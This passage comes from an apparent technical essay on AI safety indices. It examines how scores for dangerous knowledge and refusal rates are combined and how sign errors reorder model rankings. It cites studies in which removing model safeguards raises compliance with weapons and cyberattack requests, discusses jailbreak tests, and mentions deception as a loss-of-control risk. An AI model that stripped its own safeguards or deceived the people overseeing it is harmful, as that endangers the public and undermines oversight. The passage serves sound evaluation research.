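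The product rule does badly on a more direct check in the study. Bowen and colleagues graded whether the models' open-ended answers were correct, which is close to what the product is supposed to predict. For Llama-3.1-70B, the product rose from 0.35 to 0.59 after retraining, but open-ended accuracy stayed at 0.15. For Llama-3.2-1B, the product more than tripled while open-ended accuracy fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

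This evidence is weak. With 39 questions, 0.15 is about six correct answers. The grading was also inconsistent, since it recorded Llama-3.2-3B as answering 18% of the questions correctly but complying with only 16%. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more. Still, picking the right answer from four options is easier than writing one without options, so the product probably overstates how often an attacker would get good information.

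### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The same four researchers turned the product into a standard measurement. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The ideal test would pair realistic requests with expert-written answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one would itself be dangerous, so they multiply WMDP accuracy by the compliance rate.

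The toolkit measures the two factors separately. It scores knowledge from the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, much as the original WMDP scoring does. Otherwise, a refusal could be marked as a wrong answer, which would lower both factors and count the refusal twice in the product.

Dombrowski and colleagues created a new set of requests to measure compliance, because the existing ones mostly concern ordinary crime. They had a DeepSeek model generate questions about weapons and cyberattacks, then removed those that Llama Guard classed as safe. This left 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity, all without answers. They again used StrongREJECT to judge whether the models helped.

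They applied the toolkit to Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Accuracy on WMDP biology rose with size from about 55% to 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, so multiplying accuracy by compliance gave most of them a score below 0.05. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%.

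The safety gap is the difference between a model's products before and after the removal. If accuracy doesn't change, it is

Safety gap = a × (c_after − c_before)

If compliance went from 5% to 95% in both cases, the gap would be about 0.50 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.77 for one with 85% accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama models and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. The products of the original Llama models stayed roughly constant with size, because the larger ones knew more but also refused more. Anyone who tested only these original versions would have concluded that size did not affect the danger.

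Dombrowski and colleagues describe the product as "only a proxy measure". The WMDP questions are harmless, so a model that does well on them may do worse on dangerous ones, and the product would then overestimate the risk. The product also doesn't reflect some losses in answer quality that an attacker would notice. In their results, one way of removing the safeguards left WMDP accuracy intact but lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points.

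### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China, tracks both knowledge and safeguards in current models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which produced the chemistry results described earlier, began in late 2025 with models from 15 developers. It gives models capability scores, safety scores and a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

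Under the product rule, such an index would be capability × (1 − safety), with both scores running from 0 to 1. Concordia AI also publishes a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which doesn't depend on any formula. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. If an index rises with capability and falls with safety, its riskiest model will be on this frontier, whether the index adds the two scores or multiplies them.

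The frontier narrows down which models might be the most dangerous but doesn't rank them. Heron and Plover would both be on it, since Heron knows more and Plover refuses less. Most of the models on the actual frontier were reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

The platform's first report covered models released over the previous year. The highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures are based on a running maximum, which cannot fall, so they reflect the riskiest model and not the typical one. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, while scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked and then declined in the three misuse areas.

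Changes in the underlying test scores help explain the increases. The top score on WMDP cybersecurity rose 28% over the year, from 68.9 to 88.0. Under a plain product rule, this alone would raise the risk by 28% for a model whose compliance stayed the same. On a test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose 66%, from 55.4 to 91.7. In chemistry, knowledge rose only slightly and refusal rates hardly improved, which fits the smaller increase of 17%.

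The choice of refusal test also matters a lot in biology. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than four fifths of the requests, compared with 15% of the models on another set. A model's compliance rate, and therefore the product of its knowledge and compliance, could differ severalfold between the two sets.

The 50% increase for loss of control needs a different interpretation, because the danger there is what a model might do without being asked. The second factor is then something like the model's readiness to deceive, rather than its readiness to help an attacker. The platform tests readiness to deceive with a measure of honesty.

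The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported in August that the risk indices had since risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of the platform had launched on 19 July 2026, so the newer figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. The WMDP cybersecurity score was already 88.0, so further progress on that test could raise a plain product by at most 14%. A severalfold rise would have to come from worse safeguards, from tests where scores were further from the maximum or from a change in the method.

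### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

Under a risk framework it developed with Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend work on red models until they have reduced the risk. AI45Lab, which publishes the framework and has updated it to version F1.5, lists severity and likelihood scales among the framework's main parts.

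Like the product rule, the framework treats harm as requiring several conditions at once. Its threat scenarios combine a deployment environment, a source of the threat and a capability that makes the attack possible. A chemical attack, for example, needs a model with the relevant knowledge, someone who wants to use it and a setting in which that person can get answers. Removing any one of these would stop the attack.

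On a plot of chemical knowledge against refusal, zones could be drawn to match the product rule. To keep the product at or below 0.05, a model with 40% accuracy must refuse at least 87.5% of harmful requests. At 75% accuracy it must refuse 93.3%, and at 100% it must refuse 95%. The boundary is therefore a curve, with the required refusal rate rising as knowledge grows. Fixed thresholds on the two axes, like those in FAR.AI's study, don't adjust for this.

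### Distance from an ideal score

Multiplication isn't the only alternative to an average. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank models by how close they come to perfect scores on both safety (*x*) and performance (*y*):

Score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The distance formula is meant to reward balance. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same average as one with 0.7 on both, but the formula gives the unbalanced model 0.64 and the balanced one 0.70. Li, Han and their co-authors also considered the root mean square, √((x² + y²) / 2), and rejected it because it gives the unbalanced model a higher score, 0.73 to 0.70.

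Higher performance counts as better on this leaderboard, so entering raw WMDP accuracy as *y* would be a sign error. A misuse index that borrowed the formula would use the refusal rate and inverted accuracy instead. Heron would then score 0.47 and Plover 0.62, a much wider gap than under the average, in the same direction. The formula lowers Heron's score for being unbalanced, but an unbalanced model can be perfectly good against misuse, since one strong defence may be enough.

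The rejected root mean square suits misuse better. Applied to the same protective scores, it measures how far a model is from the worst case, a model that knows everything and always helps. It gives Heron 0.69 and Plover 0.63, which agrees with the product rule. But it isn't a full substitute, because a model that knew everything and refused every request would score only 0.71, while the product rule would give it no risk.

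### A geometric mean that counts one thing twice

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, combined four scores for twelve models with a geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. The scores were:

- the attack success rate, meaning how often a model complied with harmful requests placed inside published jailbreak prompts
- the share of confused replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance
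- the uplift, or how much the jailbreak prompts raised the success rate above that of plain requests
- the gap between success rates on cybercrime and on weapons-related requests

Pal rescaled each score so that the worst of the twelve models got 0 and the best got 100. Gemini-2.5-Pro got a composite score of 100 and Qwen2.5-0.5B got 0.

Pal warns that this composite "counts ASR twice" (ASR is the attack success rate). Uplift is the jailbreak success rate minus the success rate on plain requests, which was low, so uplift closely followed the jailbreak success rate. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the jailbreak success rate was 70.8% and the uplift was 59.0 points; for Gemini-2.5-Pro, they were 9.4% and 7.6 points. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.996. Dropping uplift from the composite would raise the score of Mixtral-8x7B, which did poorly on both measures, from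 about 58 to about 62.

The same mistake has a larger effect when scores are multiplied. Multiplying WMDP accuracy by both a compliance rate and a closely related jailbreak success rate would nearly square the compliance factor. A model four times as compliant as another would then look about sixteen times as risky.

Another problem is that min-max scaling gives the worst model on each score a zero, which makes that model's geometric mean zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B's composite of 0 means only that it was the worst of these twelve models on at least one score. Pal therefore offers the composite as a description of the models, not as a calibrated measure.

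A geometric mean of protective scores is also easy to confuse with the product rule, since both multiply. Suppose a model answers every WMDP question correctly and refuses every harmful request. Its inverted accuracy is 0 and its refusal rate is 1, so the geometric mean is 0, the least safe score possible, because one protective score of 0 is enough to make the whole mean 0. The product rule instead multiplies the hazards, which are an accuracy of 1 and a compliance rate of 0. The result is also 0, but it means no risk, because the rule treats a model as safe if either hazard is absent.

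### Scores are not probabilities

The product rule comes from probability theory, but neither of its inputs is the probability that an attacker needs. WMDP accuracy includes lucky guesses. Applying the goalposts described earlier, without the inversion, gives

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

with anything below zero counted as zero. This correction can change the order of the models. Before it, the retrained Llama-3.2-1B has a product of 0.21 and the original Llama-3.1-8B has 0.11, so the smaller model looks about twice as risky. But its accuracy of 0.23 is no better than guessing. After the correction its risk is 0, and that of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.08. An index that multiplies raw accuracy therefore punishes helpful but ignorant models for knowledge they don't have.

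Some knowledge scores can't be multiplied by a compliance rate. FUSE measures knowledge in logits, which are negative for below-average models, so multiplying would make those models look less risky the more they comply.

Compliance rates usually come from a single attempt at each request, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would get Heron's help 64% of the time. Heron's risk would then be 0.48, higher than Plover's, which can't exceed Plover's accuracy of 0.40. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Tests with several rounds of conversation still give a more realistic value of *c* than single-attempt tests.

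An attack may also need several correct answers. If it needed five, and a model that agreed once kept helping, the formula would use a⁵ instead of a for accuracy. Heron's risk would then be 0.012 and Plover's 0.004, which reverses their order again. An index maker who multiplies doesn't have to choose weights in the usual sense, because doubling one factor for every model leaves the ranking unchanged. But they do have to choose an exponent for each factor, and the plain product sets both to 1 without evidence that attacks work that way.

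Small compliance rates also make the product sensitive to measurement error. Heron helped with 10 of 200 requests, so the 95% interval for its compliance rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. Its product could range from 0.02 to 0.07, more than a threefold difference, while its equal-weight average would move by only about 0.03. The product estimates relative risk least precisely for the best-defended models, and telling them apart would take thousands of requests instead of hundreds.

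## How the convention changes which model ranks as safest

An index maker can average in a hazard-knowledge score as it stands, invert it first, or leave it out. Some models keep the same rank under all three conventions, while others move from last to first. Whether a model's rank changes depends on how much the models differ in protective scores and in dangerous knowledge.

### When two models swap places

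Suppose an index gives equal weight to *n* tests, of which one measures hazardous knowledge and the rest are protective. Model A's protective scores add up to *D* points more than model B's, and A scores *g* points higher on hazardous knowledge. Either number can be negative. A's lead over B in the index is then:

| Treatment of the hazard-knowledge score | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Added | (*D* + *g*) / *n* |
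| Inverted | (*D* − *g*) / *n* |
| Omitted | *D* / (*n* − 1) |

If an index averages six tests, one of dangerous knowledge and five protective, the convention can change which of two models ranks as safer. For example, model A might score 30 points higher than model B on the knowledge test and 12 points higher in total on the protective tests. A then leads by 7 points if the knowledge score is added, leads by 2.4 if it is omitted, and trails by 3 if it is inverted. The 10-point difference between adding and inverting is 2*g*/*n*, where *g* is the gap in knowledge scores and *n* is the number of tests, so it doesn't depend on the protective scores.

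The two signs rank A and B in opposite orders exactly when |*g*| is greater than |*D*|. If the protective gap is larger, a wrong sign changes the size of the lead but not which model is ahead.

Omitting the dangerous-knowledge score ranks models by their protective scores alone. When adding and inverting the knowledge score rank two models differently, omission gives the same order as adding if the more knowledgeable model has higher protective scores, and the same order as inverting if it has lower ones. Newer models often know more and refuse more reliably, so an index that omits knowledge can rank models much like one with a sign error.

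More protective tests make a reversal less likely, but only if the models differ on them. In an index with one knowledge test and five protective tests, a 30-point knowledge gap outweighs an average lead of less than 6 points on the other five. If WMDP's three subjects make up half of a six-test index, as they could for someone using Inspect Evals, a 30-point gap on each subject outweighs an average lead of less than 30 points on the three protective tests.

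### Four models from 2024

The example below uses FAR.AI's figures for o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The index averages each model's refusal rate with its accuracy on WMDP chemistry, which Bowen and colleagues didn't do. Its values are ranges because the figures they published are approximate.

| Model | Knowledge added | Knowledge inverted | Knowledge omitted | Risk under the product rule |
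|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 77.5–82.5 (1st) | 55–60 (3rd) | 85–90 | 7.0–11.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70–72.5 (2nd) | 65–67.5 (2nd) | 85–90 | 5.5–8.25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65–67.5 (3rd) | 70–72.5 (1st) | 85–90 | 4.5–6.75% |
| GPT-4o | 60–62.5 (4th) | 37.5–40 (4th) | 50 | 35–37.5% |

Adding the knowledge score puts o1 first because it has the highest chemistry knowledge score of the three models that refuse well. Inverting the score moves o1 to third and puts Gemini first. The ranges within each column don't overlap, so both orders hold for any true values within the published ranges. Omitting the score leaves o1, Claude and Gemini nearly tied.

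GPT-4o always ranks last, whichever sign the knowledge score has. It has about as much chemistry knowledge as o1 but refuses 35 to 40 points less often, so the refusal gap (*D*) is far larger than the knowledge gap (*g*) and the sign can't change their order. Between o1 and Gemini, the refusal gap is at most 5 points and the knowledge gap is at least 25, so the sign determines which of them ranks as safer.

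The published ranges don't include sampling error, and each of the 39 requests accounts for about 2.6 points of refusal rate. Claude and Gemini would swap places under either sign if one refused four more requests than the other, which could easily happen with a different set of questions. Undoing the reversal between o1 and Gemini would take a difference of at least ten requests.

Under the product rule, the top three models are too close to rank. Claude's risk range overlaps with both Gemini's and o1's, and o1's lowest possible risk (7.0%) is barely above Gemini's highest (6.75%). One more harmful answer from Gemini would raise its risk by about 1.2 percentage points.

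### Twelve models from FUSE

The FUSE results allow a similar comparison with models released up to August 2026. Jin and colleagues say that readers should never sum the entries of a profile. The ranking below is a new calculation from their scores, not one of their findings, and it averages the entries only to show the effect of doing so.

The calculation uses accuracy on the 304 hazard-specific questions, the defence score and the non-compliance rate. On each measure, the model with the lowest score gets 1 point and the model with the highest gets 12, and tied models share points. The calculation then adds, leaves out or reverses the knowledge points. The last three columns rank the models, with 1 as the safest.

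| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Defence | Non-compliance | Added | Omitted | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 99.6 | 23.0% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 2 | 3 | 4= |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 94.4 | 11.0% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.7% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 5= | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 5= | 7 | 11 |
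| Claude Opus 4 | 73.7% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.7% | 71.0 | 0.5% | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60.2% | 76.2 | 3.0% | 9 | 8 | 4= |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 66.3 | 0.5% | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.6% | 65.3 | 0.0% | 12 | 12 | 9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rank changes the most, from joint fifth when the index adds the knowledge score to second from last when it inverts the score, because the model correctly answered the largest number of hazardous questions. Claude 3 Haiku rises from ninth to joint fourth, mainly because it answered few of them correctly. Of the 66 pairs of models, 19 swap places between the two conventions.

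The Claude Opus models do well under either sign partly because many of their replies came back empty, and FUSE counts empty replies as safe. A stricter version uses only conversations with at least one visible reply and counts only refusals that the model wrote out. In this version, the sign changes which model ranks as safest. GPT-5.4 ranks first when knowledge is added but sixth when it is inverted, while Claude Opus 4.5 moves from fourth to first.

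The choice of knowledge questions also affects the ranking. If knowledge is measured by accuracy on all 3,773 questions instead of the hazardous 304, and empty replies again count as safe, GPT-5.5 ranks first when knowledge is added and fifth when it is inverted. The 304-question scores have a standard error of about 2.6 points, and several models' scores are closer together than that, so a difference of one or two places means little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall is much harder to attribute to chance.

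Including a second protective measure limits how much inversion distorts the ranking. When defence is the only protective measure, GPT-5.5 drops from first to joint sixth after inversion, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rises from last to fifth.

### Standardising and win rates

The method an index uses to put tests on a common scale also affects how many models swap places. The table below repeats the FUSE comparison with three such methods, using the same models and the same three measures.

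| Method | Pairs that swap places when the sign changes |
|---|---|
| Original scores, 0 to 100 | 8 of 66 |
| Standardised scores | 14 of 66 |
| Ranks | 19 of 66 |

Across these models, the standard deviation is 14.3 points for defence scores and 7.3 points for accuracy on the hazardous questions. Standardising divides each score by its standard deviation, so a point of accuracy counts for almost twice as much as a point of defence.

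Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, leads GPT-5.4 by 5.2 points on defence, while GPT-5.4 leads by 4.9 on hazardous knowledge. In an average of the original scores, Opus ranks higher whether knowledge is added or subtracted. After standardisation, Opus's defence lead is 0.36 and GPT-5.4's knowledge lead is 0.67, so GPT-5.4 ranks higher if knowledge is added.

Standardising can increase or reduce the effect of a wrong sign on the ranking. It reduces the effect when the protective scores are closer together than the knowledge scores, because it stretches the small protective differences. Those differences may be mostly noise, so the resulting order isn't necessarily more reliable.

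Some leaderboards use a win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a test. Averaging win rates gives the same order as averaging ranks. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a proof. For *M* models,

Mean win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (*M* − 1)

The positions in the twelve-model table are therefore also what a leaderboard based on win rates would show.

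A win rate does not reflect the size of the gap between two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hazardous knowledge and 25.7 points higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and each counts as one win. If the sign is wrong, even the 0.7-point lead in hazardous knowledge counts as a full win on a supposed safety test.

Stanford's HELM leaderboards originally used mean win rates because their tests had different scales. In 2025, HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the switch. Win rates depend on which models are compared, and small changes in a score can have a large effect on them. Both problems also affect an index with a sign error. For example, adding several older models whose knowledge lies between that of A and B widens the gap between A's and B's win rates, although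 neither A nor B has changed.

### Refusal tests that nearly every model passes

When all the models do well on the refusal tests, *D* is close to zero and almost any difference in knowledge can decide the ranking. Bowen and colleagues' results for Meta's original Llama models are an example. The table averages each model's refusal rate on AdvBench, the set of general harmful requests, with its accuracy on WMDP chemistry.

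| Model | AdvBench refusals | WMDP chemistry | Knowledge added | Knowledge inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98% | 22% | 60.0 (5th) | 88.0 (1st) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 28% | 63.5 (4th) | 85.5 (2nd) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 54% | 76.5 (1st) | 72.5 (3rd) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 64% | 74.5 (2nd) | 60.5 (4th) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 66% | 67.5 (3rd) | 51.5 (5th) |

The three smallest models score within a point of each other on refusals, so their order reverses when the sign of the dangerous-knowledge score changes. Adding the score ranks the 8-billion-parameter model first because it knows more chemistry. Inverting it moves the smallest model from last to first because that model is weak.

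With a harder refusal test, some pairs of models can rank in the same order under either sign for the knowledge score. On the 39 dangerous chemistry requests, Llama-3.2-1B refused 74% and Llama-3.2-3B refused 84%. That 10-point gap is larger than their 6-point knowledge gap, so Llama-3.2-3B ranks as safer either way.

Several current models also score close to the maximum on ordinary safety tests, so their ranking can depend on any test where they still differ. In the HELM Safety results from May 2026, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's five scores add up to 489 points out of 500, GPT-5.5's to 487 and Claude Opus 4.7's to 481. If HELM added WMDP as a sixth test, and Qwen and GPT-5.5 differed by more than 2 points in accuracy, the sign given to WMDP would determine which of them ranked higher. For Qwen and Claude, the difference would have to be more than 8 points.

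### How other choices reorder leaderboards

Changing how tests are weighted can change a leaderboard's ranking even when every score has the correct sign. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of ability. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights. In 38% of them, the top model differed from the one under equal weights, and 23 models ranked first in total. Even when the weights stayed fairly close to equal, the top model changed 12% of the time.

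Removing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also changed the ranking. The overall order stayed largely intact because MMLU-Pro ranks the models almost the same way as BBH, another test on the leaderboard (a correlation of 0.96). Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Sha and Zhao didn't reverse any tests. Reversing a test changes its weight from plus one to minus one, which is twice as large a change as dropping it to zero. A sign error could still affect a real safety index less than the changes in their study affected rankings, because an index may compare a dozen models with large differences between them rather than thousands with small differences.

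They also prove a limit on what an average can represent. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above this value with both of them:

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

In FUSE, the rank correlation between knowledge and defence is 0.557, so an average of the two ranks can correlate with each at up to 0.88. Inverting knowledge, which gives the correct orientation, changes ρ to −0.557 and lowers the limit to 0.47. The correctly oriented average is a poor guide to either measure because it combines two rankings that tend to disagree. The average with the wrong sign looks more coherent, but it mostly tracks how advanced the models are.

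Replacing the average with a different rule can also change the rankings substantially. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of evaluation scores, ranks models by their weakest result instead of their mean. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 in mathematics. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, one model moved 21 places and the two methods' top fives had no model in common. The rank correlation between the methods was still 0.89, so a high correlation doesn't show that two rankings agree on which model comes first.

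If each model were scored by its weakest result, a sign error would be especially harmful in the four-model example. With knowledge added, GPT-4o's weakest score is its 50% refusal rate and Gemini's is its 45% chemistry accuracy, so GPT-4o would rank as safer than Gemini despite helping with far more of the dangerous requests. With knowledge inverted, o1 and GPT-4o would tie at 25–30, because inverted chemistry knowledge would be the weakest score for both and their very different refusal rates wouldn't count.

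### Scoring choices within a safety test

The protective scores can also change depending on how graders treat unclear answers. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their AI judge gave 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for anything ambiguous, including gibberish. They then recalculated the rankings with ambiguous answers counted as harmful, counted as safe, given partial credit or left out.

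In a comparison of 16 of the models, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.44 places on HarmBench, where 55% of the answers were ambiguous, and 0.75 places on SimpleSafetyTests, where 6% were. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common for less fluent answers. Counting ambiguous answers as safe therefore favours the same weak models that inversion already favours.

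In other studies, the rankings were much more stable. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a multimodal test of safety risks specific to Korean culture, tried four rules for combining the verdicts of two AI judges. On one part of the test, the average rate of successful attacks on the 12 models was 33.1% according to one judge and 24.0% according to the other. But the most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four rules.

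*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 versions of the instructions given to a judge. The rankings of six models agreed closely, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. DeepSeek always ranked least safe and MiniMax safest. Most reversals were among the four models in the middle, whose scores were similar.

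Changing the sign of a knowledge score can reorder models whose knowledge scores are far apart. That is why o1 and Gemini swap places so decisively, although their refusal rates are nearly the same. A different judge or different judging instructions would mainly reorder models that were already close, because the definition of safety stays roughly the same.

### Rules that limit the effect of one test

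A median limits the effect of a single wrong sign. Suppose a model's protective scores are 95, 93, 90, 88 and 85, and its WMDP accuracy is 80. The mean is 88.5 if the accuracy is included unchanged and 78.5 if it is first inverted to 20, but the median is 89 either way. However, the median also hides the hazard. A developer who used unlearning to remove the model's dangerous knowledge would not raise the median until the inverted score passed 88.

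Another option is to compare each pair of models by counting the tests each one wins. A sign error on one test then moves that win from one model to the other. If A beats B by five tests to one, the error can't change the winner, but a four-to-two result could become a tie.

Gordienko and colleagues compared these rules to find out how easily a developer could reach the top of a leaderboard by training on its tests. They assumed that training on a test raises a model's score on it to 100%. On MMLU's 57 subjects, with 22 models, a typical model would need to train on 16 subjects to come first under the mean, 23 under the median, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under the mean win rate. The mean win rate was also the hardest rule to rig on BBH, requiring training on 22 of the 24 tasks, compared with 12 or 13 under the other rules.

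Win rates therefore better resist a developer who trains on a few tests, even though they amplified the sign error in the FUSE calculation. A method that limits one problem may not limit the other, because a sign error affects every model's score on one test, while training on the tests changes one model's scores on several.

A sign error can also make the ranking easier to rig. Gordienko and colleagues show that when an index averages its scores, the easiest strategy is to train on the tests where the model has the most room to improve, until the gains close the gap with the leader. If the index adds the knowledge score, Gemini 1.5 Pro's two scores total about 27.5 points less than o1's. Perfect refusals would gain Gemini only about 12.5 points, while a perfect score on WMDP chemistry would gain it 55. Its developer could therefore reach the top of the safety ranking by training on chemical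 weapons questions alone, but not by making the model refuse every harmful request.

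## Whether a wrong sign can be detected

Psychologists often deal with wrong signs because questionnaires mix statements that point in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" will probably disagree with "I prefer to be alone", so a researcher measuring sociability must reverse one answer before adding the two. Statistical software has a standard check for items that someone forgot to reverse, but this check can give the wrong sign for a hazard-knowledge score in a safety index. Checks based on what the index is supposed to mean are more reliable.

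### The check used for questionnaires

The software correlates each item with the total of all the others, and a negative result makes the item suspect. R Documentation's *Find two estimates of reliability* describes this check in psych, a package for the statistics language R. The same function reports Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well *n* items agree:

α = *n* / (*n* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

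If the items rise and fall together, the total varies far more than the separate items do, and α approaches 1. An item that should have been reversed but wasn't cancels some of that variation and can push α below zero. In an example from *Coefficient α (Part II)*, a statistics tutorial, five questions on openness give an α of −0.16 because higher scores on two of them indicate less openness. Based on the tutorial's correlations, reversing those two raises α to about 0.60.

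The psych package can also reverse items automatically. William Revelle, who wrote the function, used to leave this setting on, but users complained that it was too easy to miss the reversals, even with a warning. The setting is now off by default, although a note on the same help page still describes it as on. According to Personality Project's *Alpha*, one related function warns and reverses, another reverses without a warning, and a third does neither. An index maker who uses such software should check the signs in the output.

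### Why the check misleads

The questionnaire check assumes that all the items measure one trait, but safety tests often don't. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on eight benchmarks. Three factors, for refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests models on harmless requests that look harmful, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with two refusal tests, so the check would flag it even in an index that counts usefulness in a model's favor.

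With WMDP, the problem is general ability. Ren and colleagues reported correlations with ability of −0.875 for inverted WMDP biology, 0.822 for ETHICS and 0.812 for TruthfulQA. If ability is the only thing WMDP shares with the other tests, its expected correlation with each is the product of their correlations with ability. For inverted WMDP, that gives −0.72 with ETHICS, −0.71 with TruthfulQA and about −0.78 with the total of the two. The check therefore flags the inverted score, which has the correct sign, and passes raw accuracy, which has the wrong sign but a correlation of about +0.78.

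The result depends on the other tests in the index. The table adds three jailbreak tests from the same study, on which more capable models tended to do worse. One uses human-written prompts (−0.314), one has an attacking model rewrite its requests (−0.428), and one adds nonsense text found by an automated search (−0.284).

| Other tests in the index | Sum of their correlations with ability | Inverted WMDP against the rest | Raw WMDP against the rest |
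|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, TruthfulQA | 1.63 | −0.78 | +0.78 |
| ETHICS, TruthfulQA, three jailbreak tests | 0.61 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| TruthfulQA, three jailbreak tests | −0.21 | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Three jailbreak tests | −1.03 | +0.47 | −0.47 |

If the sum in the second column is positive, the check favours the wrong sign. Dropping ETHICS from the five other tests changes which sign it favours. The jailbreak tests probably also share something besides ability, which would change the size of the correlations in the table but not their signs.

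An index made only of behaviour tests and WMDP may also have this problem. Among the twelve FUSE models, ranks for hazardous knowledge correlate at +0.46 with the combined ranks for defence and non-compliance, so the check would again favour adding the knowledge score.

Twelve models are also too few for a firm answer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares ten models trained by AI agents, any correlation weaker than 0.65 in either direction could be due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent trade-off between two tests that disappeared with more models. One test measured how often a model recognized harmless records of AI agents' actions as harmless, and the other, AgentHarm, measured how far the model avoided completing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with eighteen. A quarter of random seven-model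 groups drawn from the eighteen gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Weights from a principal component

Some index makers set the weights by principal component analysis, as Ren and colleagues did for tests of ability, where knowledge should raise the score. In a set of safety tests, the models may still differ most in ability, and the weights will then again reflect ability.

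For ETHICS, TruthfulQA and inverted WMDP biology, the correlations above give weights of about 0.57, 0.57 and −0.59. The negative weight cancels the inversion, so the index rises with dangerous knowledge. If the index maker enters raw WMDP biology accuracy instead, its weight becomes +0.59 and the index stays the same, so orienting the tests beforehand makes no difference.

This component accounts for about 80% of the variation in the three tests. That figure measures how much the tests have in common, so the result can look convincing even if what they share isn't safety. An index maker can avoid the error by deciding each test's sign first and rejecting any weights that contradict those signs.

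Weights estimated from only a few models may also be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues compared the components from five measures and eighteen models with those expected from random data, and found none worth keeping.

### When correlations do help

Correlations can still show whether higher scores in a column mean more or less dangerous knowledge, at least among models that haven't undergone unlearning. If a column labelled "WMDP safety" correlates at +0.85 with MMLU, it probably contains raw accuracies. The same check could identify an unlabelled error rate before someone inverts it a second time. It would work less well if the models had similar scores.

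Another option is to remove the effect of ability before comparing tests. Wang and colleagues ranked 19 models on AgentHarm and on a jailbreak test, subtracted the part of each rank that the model's ability rank predicted, and correlated the remainders. The correlation was +0.72, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Reversing the scoring of either test would have made it −0.72, so this method could expose a wrong sign on a refusal test. It is less promising for WMDP, because if WMDP shares only ability with the other tests, removing ability leaves no correlation whose sign could be checked.

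### Changing one score at a time

A more direct check is to change one score, hold everything else fixed and see which way the index moves. A safety index that includes the knowledge score must not fall when a model's hazardous knowledge falls, or rise when its refusals weaken. The table applies this check to the hypothetical Heron, using an equal-weight average of knowledge and behaviour, and includes some extreme cases.

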